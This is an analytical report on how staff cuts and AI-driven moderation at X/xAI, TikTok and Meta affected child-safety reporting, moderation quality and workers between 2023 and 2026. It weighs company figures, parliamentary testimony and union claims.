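X's failures with known images are closer in time to its staff cuts. From March to May 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory researchers found several dozen known abuse images on Twitter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Catholic News Agency's *Twitter fails to block some child pornography*. Hash matching should have caught them. By then Twitter had lost most of its safety engineers, so nobody may have noticed that the matching had stopped working properly. This is only an inference, because the researchers were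 observing the platform from outside. Twitter then appeared to fix the fault, so somebody there could still do so once they knew about it. Meanwhile, it was starting to charge for the data access that such checks depended on.

Faithwire's *Inside the Fight Against Elon Musks X and the Vile Child Content* (2025) reports that Thorn, an outside supplier of detection technology, told NBC News it had ended its contract with X in 2025 after months of unpaid invoices. NBC also described seemingly automated accounts that flooded certain hashtags with hundreds of posts an hour advertising abuse material. X responded by pointing to the work of its own safety engineers.

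Replacing a supplier with in-house software can be sensible, and it doesn't mean X had stopped scanning. But unless X had rebuilt its team of safety engineers since the cuts, it was giving more work to far fewer people. Not paying the supplier was a decision about money, not a result of having too few reviewers or believing in looser speech rules. The flood of advertisements is weaker evidence against the in-house system, because it may have begun before the contract ended.

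A fall in X's reports to NCMEC is weaker evidence of lost oversight than it looks. In April 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to X, Google, Microsoft and Discord about a sharp decline in their reports since the REPORT Act (Capitol Releases, 2025). Layoffs at X are unlikely to explain a decline at all four companies, which have very different staffing. Meta's total also fell in 2024, and the company attributes much of that to grouping viral copies of the same material into a single report, which saves police time.

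### Images made with AI

Generative AI adds images that no hash list contains, including altered pictures of real children. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee published an NCMEC count of 1.5 million reports from 2025 with some connection to generative AI. NCMEC's annual report puts the figure at just over 400,000. Amazon's discredited batch is about the size of the difference and probably explains it. If so, most of the reports in the larger count are false alarms about training data and aren't evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse.

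Of the remaining reports, more than 182,000 involved people possessing, making or trying to make such images. In about 145,000 of these, they had used AI to alter or otherwise engage with an existing abuse file. In another 133,000 reports, the company had supplied too little information for NCMEC to tell how AI was involved. Some offenders are classmates of the children in the pictures and use apps that make a clothed person appear naked.

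Victims can use Take It Down, an NCMEC service that turns their intimate images into hashes, which participating platforms use to detect copies. It received more than 130,000 requests in 2025. NCMEC also sent platforms more than 172,000 removal notices that year, and platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove the images and videos. Software can copy an image many times in 2.6 days, so it matters a great deal to the person pictured how quickly a platform acts on a notice.

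Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has had trouble with reports of this kind. NCMEC met xAI's staff at their headquarters in 2025 about missing user details, then had to go to X's parent company before xAI corrected the reports. Fernández (2026), who handles xAI's government relations in the Americas, describes a smoother process, saying the company promptly arranged a meeting and had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by 10 January 2026. In both accounts, xAI rebuilt its reports to include the missing details. It evidently had people who could do that, and NCMEC's difficulty was getting the company to make it a priority.

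By 22 April 2026 xAI had filed more than 127,000 reports that year, at about three times its daily rate in 2025. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and some from greater abuse of Grok, which people used from late 2025 to make sexualised images that spread on X. Fernández doesn't discuss those images or say how many people work on safety at xAI, so the letter doesn't show whether a staff shortage slowed the company's response. Product decisions are the more likely cause of the images themselves, because a company chooses what its image generator will refuse before any reviewer sees a result. Staffing would have mattered more afterwards, when someone had to read victims' complaints and get the generator changed.

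## TikTok's moderation cuts in Asia, Berlin and London

X's new owner loosened the rules while cutting staff, which makes it hard to isolate how the cuts affected moderation. The effects should be clearer at TikTok, the video platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Alistair Law, TikTok's director of public policy for northern Europe, told British MPs in March 2026 that its rules hadn't changed much, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry* (2026). But nearly all the available figures come from TikTok itself, and the company has chosen which ones to emphasise.

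### The cuts in order

| When | Where | Jobs affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Malaysia | Several hundred, many in moderation |
| October 2024 | Britain | At least 125 at risk, out of about 500 |
| February 2025 | Singapore | At least a dozen |
| Summer 2025 | Netherlands | 300 |
| Summer 2025 | Germany, including Berlin | 150 |
| August to December 2025 | London | More than 400 |
| July 2026 | Ireland | 667 to go, 320 new posts |

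The British figure for 2024 is a minimum from a quick union survey. TikTok had told 125 of the 127 workers who responded that their jobs were at risk, according to their answers in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). Not everyone at risk loses their job, and TikTok still had more than 400 trust and safety jobs in London a year later, when it put them at risk, according to The Independent's *TikTok urged to clarify how it will moderate content*. Israel, who supplies the Dutch and German figures, counts only 300 dismissals in London.

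Early reports put the 2026 cuts in Ireland at about 300 jobs. Fletcher's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* (2026) reports TikTok's statement that the restructuring would also create new roles. The 300 turned out to be roughly the net loss after 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Israel puts the gross figure at 667 posts, or 40% of TikTok's Irish workforce. The gross figure better indicates how much experience was lost, unless most of the new posts went to people who were losing their old ones.

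The Dublin office handled moderation policy for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. In an open letter that Israel quotes, the local union said the threatened jobs included people who write the rules, experts in particular languages and markets, and specialists in child abuse, extremism and self-harm. The union has a reason to stress its members' importance, but if its list is right, TikTok was cutting people whose absence might not affect removal totals for months. In September, TikTok told Dublin staff of plans for further layoffs, according to The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

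TikTok also cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore in July 2026, but didn't tell The Straits Times how many. It cut more than 450 jobs in Indonesia around the same time, but those were in the technology unit of its shopping business, so they shouldn't be counted as safety cuts.

### AI, relocation and outsourcing

Campaigners described the London cuts as replacing people with AI, but TikTok was also moving jobs to other offices and giving work to outside contractors, and each of these changes poses a different risk. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) quotes Law telling MPs in November 2025 that moderation would improve through "AI, third parties and specialist teams".

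Replacement by AI is easiest to see in data labelling. About a third of the affected London jobs were in a team that did work such as labelling data for AI, according to Quinn in *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*. Law later told MPs that technical progress had overtaken this work. Pinterest's results make that plausible, but Pinterest still needs experts to label the examples it uses to check its model. Law didn't say who would now do that labelling at TikTok.

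Relocation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people. The Independent reported that TikTok was reallocating London roles to other European offices as well as to outside providers. But relocation risks losing local knowledge, such as whether a phrase is a threat in one city and a joke in another. In July 2026 the company explained its next round of cuts as centralising staff in "key operating hubs", and didn't attribute them to AI. That explanation doesn't fit Dublin well, because Dublin was TikTok's European headquarters and one of its main centres for safety work.

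With outsourcing, people still review the videos, but they work for another company and usually earn less. Agency workers in other countries were due to replace some of the London moderators, according to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103. The TUC (2025), Britain's federation of trade unions, gave Kenya and the Philippines as examples of where the work would go. Outsourced review can be good if the reviewers have enough training and time and somebody checks their decisions.

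Some of that checking took place in London. Content Quality Analysts there reviewed the decisions of outsourced moderators overseas, assessed their performance and trained them, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* by Foxglove, a non-profit supporting four of the analysts in a legal claim. TikTok closed the analysts' team in late 2025 and created another called AI Data Operations, whose job description Foxglove calls almost identical. The four analysts cite this similarity to argue that their redundancies were a sham. If they are right, TikTok probably kept checking its contractors' work, but with fewer experienced staff.

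La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026) reports that moderators in Barcelona have brought a wave of lawsuits over their work for TikTok's contractor Majorel, part of the French group TP. A Belgian woman who had moderated French, Dutch and English videos there was still taking antidepressants two years after losing the job. Her case shows that TikTok had Dutch-speaking reviewers outside the Netherlands, so closing the Dutch team didn't necessarily leave Dutch videos to software and may have left more of the distressing work to contractors.

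### TikTok's answers to Parliament

In February 2025, Law told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that human moderators needed "nuance, skills and training" to deal with hate and misinformation, according to Vibe 107.6's *TikTok faces legal action over moderator cuts*. TikTok told its London trust and safety staff in August that their jobs were at risk, and in October the TUC and online safety campaigners asked the committee to investigate.

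Law first replied on 20 October, saying that the changes were meant only to make moderation faster and more effective, and that most of the people affected weren't front-line moderators. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, then asked what the threatened jobs contributed to moderation, whether TikTok had assessed the risks to users, and whether outside companies would take over the work. The deadline for answers was 10 November.

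TikTok replied on 7 November that its own analysis indicated a "positive impact on user safety", but it gave the committee neither the data nor a risk assessment. Onwurah, the committee's chair, said the company had "come up empty". Her best reason was that TikTok had cited evidence without producing any, seven months after telling the committee it was accountable to Parliament. She also pointed out that TikTok had repeatedly acknowledged the limits of AI moderation. Her weaker argument cited reports of AI advising people on suicide. A chatbot's dangerous advice is little evidence of how well a different system finds dangerous videos.

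The claim about front-line staff is hard to reconcile with Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025), which says the plan ended all content moderation in London and put hundreds of moderators at risk. If most of the 400 or so people affected weren't on the front line, at most about 200 were. The two sides may define a moderator differently. The quality analysts, for example, still moderated some videos.

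If Law is right, though, many of the people TikTok cut were labelling data or training other teams to interpret the rules, the two kinds of work Law described to MPs in March. Mistakes in that work can spread further than a reviewer's mistake on one video, because they can affect every decision that depends on the labels or training. The fact that TikTok mostly spared the front line is therefore weak evidence that the cuts were safe. Law also argued, more convincingly, that TikTok tests each change for speed and effectiveness before making it, and that the remaining specialists can concentrate on difficult cases and new trends.

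Law said TikTok had shared some of its test data with Ofcom. The evidence the committee wanted may therefore exist, and may even support the company. TikTok has good reasons to keep some details of its systems from people who want to evade them, but it could have given MPs error rates from before and after the change without helping those people. Ofcom can now press for more, because TikTok, Meta and X lost their court challenge to its data demands in October 2026.

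The committee also complained that TikTok had misled it about timing. While the company was calling the cuts "still proposals only", more than 400 workers had agreed to leave and only five remained in consultation, according to a Sky News report that Newsio republished. A union official said people had already handed in their laptops and passes. Law replied in March that the process hadn't finished, because some staff had signed settlements but others were still being consulted. This may be correct under employment law, but with only five people left in consultation, the committee had little chance of influencing the outcome.

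On the day of the March hearing, a police report described offenders using TikTok's virtual gifts to reward children for acts such as doing handstands in a skirt during livestreams. Daniel Zeichner, an MP on the committee, said a person would have spotted this instantly. Anyone watching probably would have, but Law said users upload about 100 million videos a day, and no plausible number of reviewers could watch them all, let alone every livestream. Nobody at the hearing established whether the abuse began before or after the cuts. The incident is better evidence that TikTok still needs staff who can act on outside warnings. Law met the police within days of learning about the report.

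### What the figures show about quality

The figures in the table are worldwide. They come from Law's statement to MPs in March 2026 and two letters, TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025) and TikTok (2026).

| Measure | Earlier quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed (fourth quarter, 2024 and 2025) | 153.1m | 175.3m |
| Rule-breaking videos as a share of those published (fourth quarter) | 0.7% | 0.5% |
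| Removals within 24 hours (third quarter, 2024 and 2025) | 92.1% | 95% |
| Removals before any views (third quarter) | 85.5% | 90% |
| Removals before 1,000 views (third quarter) | 98.2% | 98% |
| Misinformation videos removed (fourth quarter) | 1.3m | 2.8m |
| Misinformation removals before any views (fourth quarter) | 80.1% | 93% |

TikTok makes a good case that automated moderation is faster. The share of removed videos that had been viewed before removal fell from 14.5% to about 10% in a year. The improvement was larger for misinformation, where TikTok removed more than twice as many videos, yet the number viewed before removal fell from about 258,000 to 196,000. Software can check a video at upload and act before anyone watches it, which a reviewer working through a queue often can't do.

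In both years, about 2% of removed videos had reached 1,000 views before removal, so these figures show no improvement in catching videos before they spread. That share would be 3.5 million videos in a quarter with 175 million removals, and those videos probably account for most of the views that removed videos receive. TikTok checks videos again when they pass certain view counts and sends some of them to a person. A good reviewer could prevent the most harm in these cases.

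Most of the gains also came before the London cuts took effect. In the third quarter of 2025, TikTok had already started cutting its Dutch and German teams but still employed many of the London staff, so better software achieved the gains up to then while many of those people were still there. The fourth quarter is more relevant, but TikTok didn't finish the London cuts until the end of it.

None of these percentages accounts for violations that TikTok never found. At the hearing, the MP Freddie van Mierlo said a search that morning had turned up numerous videos explaining how to use Grok to make nude images of girls. Such examples show that TikTok misses some violations, but not how many or whether it now misses more. TikTok also says it removes over 99% of violations "proactively", meaning that its own teams initiate the removal without a user report or outside request. That figure doesn't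 measure missed violations either. Suppose users post 1,000 violations. If TikTok removes 900 proactively and 9 more after user reports, the proactive share is 99%. If it removes 500 proactively and 5 after reports, the share is still 99%, but 495 violations stay up instead of 91.

The share of rule-breaking videos fell from 0.7% to 0.5%, but this figure probably counts only the violations TikTok found, so it could fall either because fewer videos broke the rules or because the software missed more of them. It is also hard to reconcile with the number of uploads. At 100 million videos a day, TikTok would receive about 9.2 billion in a quarter, and 175 million removals would be 1.9% of them, nearly four times the published 0.5%. The 100 million figure may be old or very rough, or the percentage may count something else.

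The automated share of removals has also risen, but the definition may have changed. TikTok's first EU report put it at 45% for September 2023, and by October 2025 Law was citing 86%. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them "using automated detection technologies". Software that detects a video doesn't necessarily decide to remove it, so the 97% may include removals that a person approved. If the 86% and 97% figures use the same definition, people's share of removals fell from 14% to less than 3%. On a total of 188 million, that would be a drop from about 26 million videos to fewer than 6 million. As explained earlier, such a shift is weak evidence about the quality of moderation.

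Wrongful removals can also make these figures look better. If the software deletes a harmless video at upload, TikTok records another automated, proactive removal with no views. In its EU report for the second half of 2025, TikTok put the precision of its software at 97.6%. If that held worldwide, the company would have wrongly removed more than 4 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. The number of successful appeals would give a minimum for such mistakes, but TikTok's letters to MPs don't include figures for appeals or reinstated videos.

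TikTok's answers also lack up-to-date response times for user reports, the measure most likely to suffer from a shortage of people. In April 2025 the company told the committee that it responded to 82.2% of user reports within two hours and 99.7% within a day. Its letter a year later, after the London cuts, gave no comparable figures. The slower responses at X suggest that updated response times would be more useful than a more precise figure for the proactive share.

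TikTok's EU reports have to count moderators by language, so they could show whether the company lost German or Dutch speakers when it closed those teams. But they might not show a loss of experience. If TikTok replaced employees in Berlin with less experienced German-speaking contractors elsewhere, the number of German speakers would stay the same.

TikTok says it spent $2 billion on trust and safety in 2025. It also now has a dedicated crisis team, whereas during Britain's 2024 riots it had to assemble about 100 people from other teams. Both suggest that the company hasn't given up on safety. But the spending total doesn't separate software from staff, so readers can't tell from it how many people are left to check the software.

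### The workers and the union

The London dispute is also about whether TikTok was trying to stop its staff from forming a union. Foxglove says the company announced the redundancies on 22 August 2025, seven days before moderators were due to vote on recognition of the United Tech & Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union. In December two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter alleging automatic unfair dismissal and unlawful detriment (treating workers badly for using a protected right). They wanted their jobs back and compensation for lost pay. By 19 January 2026 former workers had begun tribunal action, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026).

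The quality analysts brought the second case early in 2026. They weren't in the group due to vote, but they had openly supported the campaign. According to Foxglove, TikTok rejected every union member who applied to the new AI Data Operations team and hired only non-members, and all 11 analysts who then lost their jobs belonged to the union. If a tribunal accepts this account, TikTok will need a convincing explanation of how it chose whom to hire.

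In a statement carried by Channel 103, TikTok calls the union-busting claim baseless and says the changes were part of a global reorganisation. The cuts in Germany and the Netherlands support TikTok's account, since they came weeks before the London announcement. But even within a global plan, TikTok could have chosen when to cut jobs in one city, or whose jobs to cut. In June it had promised more than 500 new jobs in Britain, which makes the August announcement look sudden, though the part of the June announcement that Foxglove quotes doesn't specify that the jobs would be in moderation.

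Foxglove also cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of the year, because some categories of video were too complex or numerous for automated tools. These documents are weak evidence on the union question, because TikTok finished the cuts at about the end of 2025, roughly when the planned period ended. They are more useful on safety, because TikTok's planners evidently thought in May that some decisions needed people. The company hasn't publicly explained what changed by August.

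A tribunal ruling on whether TikTok broke the law won't establish whether moderation got worse, since a company could time layoffs to defeat a union and still end up with better moderation. The workers' warnings about safety therefore need separate evidence. Carroll (2025) reports in *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'* that moderators who protested in September 2025 said young people might see more harmful videos. They knew the work well, but they were predicting the effects of cuts that TikTok hadn't yet completed. Lynda Ouazar told Elton that moderators protect the public from what the software misses, but she is also one of the analysts suing the company.

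The workers' descriptions of their jobs also complicate their case for keeping those jobs. Foxglove says moderators sometimes had six seconds to decide on a video, while software penalised them for pausing too long. A speaker in the House of Lords, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *TikTok*, said one moderator had to review 1,200 videos a day, which is about one every 24 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Workers told Foxglove they couldn't do the job properly at that speed. If so, TikTok was wasting much of their judgement before it laid them off, and contractors who work to the same targets will have no more time to think.

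## Meta's move to language-model enforcement, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, Meta decided to enforce its rules less, more than a year before it announced that AI would take over much of its reviewers' work. It ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, loosened some of its rules, and focused its automated searches on illegal content and the most serious violations. For less serious violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. These changes are an obvious possible cause of the fall in enforcement that followed, apart from any shortage of staff.

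### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

Meta had a good reason for the change. In December 2024 it was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States. By the summer it had cut them by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

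A company can make fewer mistakes by removing less content. On the hypothetical platform described earlier, the stricter threshold cuts wrongful removals by 90% but leaves four times as many violations up. A milder version of this seems to have happened at Meta. Removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Software also found a smaller share of violations before users reported them.

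Meta still removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, far from the collapse in enforcement that some campaigners feared. That March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying.

Meta has described prevalence as steady in most areas since then. One exception is violent or graphic content, whose prevalence has grown a great deal. The table shows the share of Facebook views that were of such content.

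| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (baseline) |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled samples |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
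| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months, from 6 or 7 in every 10,000 views to 20 or 21. Part of the increase may only reflect a change in how Meta's reviewers label samples. But Meta also reported a rise in the second quarter of 2025 and attributed it to its efforts to reduce mistakes. That rise is a real downside of enforcing less, and Meta deserves some credit for admitting it.

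Readers can't judge the effect of ending fact-checking from Meta's reports. Meta (2026) told British MPs in May that it can't calculate prevalence for misinformation as it does for bullying. It offered other figures, such as the 1.1 billion fake accounts it acted against on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. Fake accounts spread false claims, but that figure doesn't cover false claims by real people, whose posts fact-checkers also used to check.

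### How Meta counts its mistakes

To estimate precision, Meta has people recheck a sample of removals. Two people may judge the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. Meta says the measure covers most, but not yet all, of its enforcement. In the first half of 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Instagram's figure was just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, so its wrongful removals fell from about 13 in every 100 to 8 while Meta was expanding its use of language models.

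This is encouraging, but spam can dominate an overall average. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, compared with fewer than 10 million posts that threaten or incite violence. If Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam and was right 92% of the time, and removed 10 million posts as threats and was right 60% of the time, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta is aware of the problem and measures precision separately for different violations when it estimates the number of wrongful removals.

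That number was at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*, which also reports Meta's statement that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Together they amount to about 570,000 mistakes a day. If that was a tenth of the old level, Meta had been making 5.7 million mistakes a day and, at two mistakes in ten, removing at least 28 million pieces of content daily. The company had spoken only of "millions", but its December estimate left out action against large spam attacks, which may explain the gap.

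In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta calls a very brief period. Someone at Meta was evidently still monitoring the error rate closely enough to notice. Outsiders now have to wait longer to learn about such errors, because in 2026 Meta began publishing its reports twice a year instead of quarterly, to match the EU's timetable.

### The plan of March 2026

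Meta had begun using language models well before it announced a wider plan. By early 2025, the models were removing posts from reviewers' queues when they classified the posts, with high confidence, as breaking no rule. This gives reviewers more time for harder cases, but if the model is wrong, a violation stays up, no reviewer sees it, and Meta's precision figures don't count it.

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI would take over much more of the moderation work "over the next few years", and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of them. Meta said the written rules wouldn't change, and that it would deploy each system only once it consistently performed better than current methods.

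The plan uses AI mainly for repetitive review of graphic content, where the benefit to reviewers is clear, and for work against scammers, drug dealers and others who constantly change their tactics. The second use is reasonable because language models can adapt quickly to new instructions, provided that enough investigators remain to notice tactics the models miss. People are to keep the riskiest decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. NCMEC had already complained about Meta's work on police reports.

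Facebook's nudity figures are the best published sign that the new systems work outside a test. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to language models closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had said that AI would help measure prevalence from about this time. If similar models are used for enforcement and measurement, both may miss the same violating pictures, and measured prevalence will then be too low. Meta could rule this out by having people label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer.

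### Meta's tests

Meta published several test results with the plan. Its AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. It also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, all aimed at stealing login details. User reports of impersonation fell by more than 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. Another system, which Meta tested more widely, reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

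The solicitation result is the most impressive, because no change of threshold could reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals at once. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 10 of them wrongly, and so catch 90 violations. An AI system that matched Meta's description would catch 180 and wrongly remove seven or eight posts. If the test was fair, the new system is better at this task.

It is hard to tell whether the test was fair, because Meta's March announcements didn't give the number of posts, the languages, or who decided the right answer when a reviewer and the AI disagreed. Meta does say it compares its systems with its most experienced reviewers, which is a demanding standard. The setup matters especially for the claim that the AI caught twice as much. If reviewers saw only posts that users had reported, while the AI searched everything, the AI could find far more without judging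 any single post better. The same problem affects the 5,000 scam attempts, since reviewers may never have been shown them.

Meta's later figures show much smaller gains, with its systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations on average. Gains of this size are plausible given Pinterest's comparison, in which the best model scored slightly higher than a single trained reviewer. Meta's lower averages also suggest that sexual solicitation was one of the areas where the AI did best, and that gains elsewhere are smaller. Meta called these its "latest tests" in November 2026, but the Financial Times had reported identical figures in June. Either the systems hadn't measurably improved in five months, or Meta was repeating an old result.

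The model may also have changed since the tests. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and by June it had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises the Financial Times report. The 18-point differences in recall at Pinterest show that results from one model are a poor guide to another. If Meta tested Gemini and then deployed Muse Spark, it needs to repeat the tests.

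The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, welcomed parts of the plan. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says better AI could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations and improve moderation in languages with few resources. But the co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and offered to assess the systems independently. Meta would lose little by accepting, because publishing error rates by language wouldn't help anyone evade its software.

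### What the 90% refers to

In June 2026 many outlets relayed a Financial Times article of 25 June about how much Meta would replace with AI by the end of the year. They all gave the figure as 90%, but they disagreed about what it was a percentage of.

| Account | What AI replaces | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson, headline | 90% of review staff | All |
| Hutchinson, text | 90% of review tasks | All |
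| EMARKETER | More than 90% of review employees | Certain types of content |
| The News International | More than 90% of the review workload | Specific content formats |
| heise online | Nine in ten moderation tasks | Certain types of content |
| The Decoder | More than 90% of requests for human review | Some types of content |

Meta's target most likely means that, for some types of content, AI will handle more than 90% of the cases that the company would previously have sent to a person. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder both give the starting point as half of all human review requests, and it makes more sense for the target to measure requests as well than to switch to employees. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) supports this reading. EMARKETER's *Meta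 plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* and Hutchinson's headline apply the figure to employees, which looks like a misreading.

The difference matters because the remaining cases will probably be harder. Suppose 90 of every 100 cases take a minute each and the other 10 take five minutes each. If AI decides the 90 easy cases, human review time falls from 140 minutes to 50. That is a 64% drop in working time, although the caseload has fallen by 90%. If Meta cut its review staff by more than 64%, the remaining reviewers would have to hurry through the cases that need thought.

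Even on the narrower reading, Meta is moving quickly. It promised a careful transition over several years, yet AI had already taken over half of the requests three months later. The Decoder dates this to 2025, which would make the pace less abrupt but also mean that much of the change came before Meta announced it. According to the Financial Times, the switch should save billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and points to quality. It could want both, but its motive matters less than whether it will slow down if a system performs badly.

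### Contractors in Barcelona and Dublin

Many of the lost jobs were at contractors, and it isn't clear that AI caused all of the losses. In April 2025 Telus, a Canadian company that moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Barcelona, sent home as many as 2,000 people after Meta ended its contract, according to unions cited in *Meta's content moderation contractor to cut 2,000 jobs in Barcelona*. The layoffs eventually covered 2,059 people, nearly the whole workforce there, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large job cuts.

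This was almost a year before Meta's AI plan. Telus said its clients were moving services to other locations, so people elsewhere may have taken over much of the work. The decision to enforce less may also have contributed, since a company that looks for fewer violations needs fewer reviewers.

Silicon UK's *Meta Terminates Contract With Barcelona-Based Moderators* reports that the Barcelona team had moderated posts in Catalan, Dutch, French, Hebrew, Portuguese and Spanish. Meta's EU reports might reveal a loss of moderators who speak Dutch or Portuguese, but they wouldn't have to show a loss of those who speak Catalan or Hebrew, which aren't official EU languages.

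The link with AI is closer in Dublin. Covalen, an Irish contractor with about 2,000 employees, announced in April 2026 that around 700 jobs were at risk. Eurofound connects this with Meta's strategy of using fewer suppliers. Managers told staff only that "business conditions" had changed. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation (labelling data for AI systems), so at most about 220 were in moderation, quality analysis and management.

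An earlier round of layoffs in late 2025 had also mainly affected annotators. Covalen made about 300 people redundant and found other work for about 100 more. In January 2026, staff went on strike over redundancy pay and union recognition, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster.

Most of the people at risk in Meta's Dublin cuts were labelling data for AI, much like the data labellers TikTok cut in London, so headlines about Meta replacing moderators describe the cuts poorly. If better models need fewer human labels, these jobs may be the natural ones to lose. But Meta will still need people to make some new decisions as language and rules change. Its plan keeps experts to train and evaluate the models, but does not specify how many.

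### What Meta's employees describe

In November 2026 the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who described the transition very differently. Layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two thirds, according to bdnews24's summary, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Meta laid off a tenth of its workforce that spring, so the moderation cuts may have had causes other than the plan for AI moderation.

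The most useful testimony is from the employee who couldn't find the teams, because it is specific and firsthand. A platform can automate most removals safely only if someone can find the people responsible for a faulty system. In a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes at length, Meta defended the accuracy of its AI and denied political bias but gave no staffing figures. In March it had promised to strengthen its specialised team of people. It may have done so while cutting other teams. Meta could easily settle this by publishing the size of each group before and after.

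Employees also said that AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't. Meta replied that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. Both claims can be true. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in English and other widely used languages and 100 in smaller ones. If AI makes 720 in the first group and 150 in the second, the total falls by 13%, to 870, but people who post in the smaller languages face 50% more mistakes.

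Meta says its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, but a system can cover a language and still moderate it badly. The older systems covered only about 80 languages, so even a mediocre model could be an improvement in many others. An employee who remembers a good Portuguese team and a user whose language never had a team could reasonably disagree about whether the change is an improvement.

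Meta says it tests every AI model before use and monitors it continuously afterwards, but insiders told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, with too little oversight and too few measures of performance. Meta rejects that criticism. Its published precision figures and the bug it caught in late 2025 are some evidence for its account. But good overall figures don't prove that Meta has good figures for each language and rule, where a hurried rollout would be most likely to go wrong.

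They also disagree about how easily users can get a mistake corrected. Meta points out that users can appeal. An employee said it has become much harder to reach someone who can help, even for people who know somebody at the company. Both can be true, because a right to appeal doesn't guarantee that a person with enough time and knowledge will read the appeal. In March, Meta said people would still decide appeals over disabled accounts, but it didn't say who would decide appeals over individual posts.

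### Takedown counts and account bans

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 18 to 110. This fits the employees' warnings, and the timing is suggestive, but the sample is weak evidence. If takedowns doubled and the share of affected users who knew where to report them tripled, the group's count would also rise sixfold.

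The count is also very small compared with Meta's enforcement against accounts, and it doesn't show how many of the takedowns were mistakes, since some accounts may have broken the rules. A better test would be to compare the share of all 657 cases that Meta reversed after an appeal with the same share for 2025. The result would still apply only to the kinds of users who contact the group.

Monitors also reported surges in restrictions around political events in Brazil, Turkey, the EU and the United States. Some employees worry that AI makes contentious decisions easier to hide, because it is hard to see why the AI made them. Meta says that it applies the same rules to everyone and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are baseless. Even without political intent on Meta's part, its software could make more mistakes during elections, when people argue more, quote opponents'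 insults and invent new slogans.

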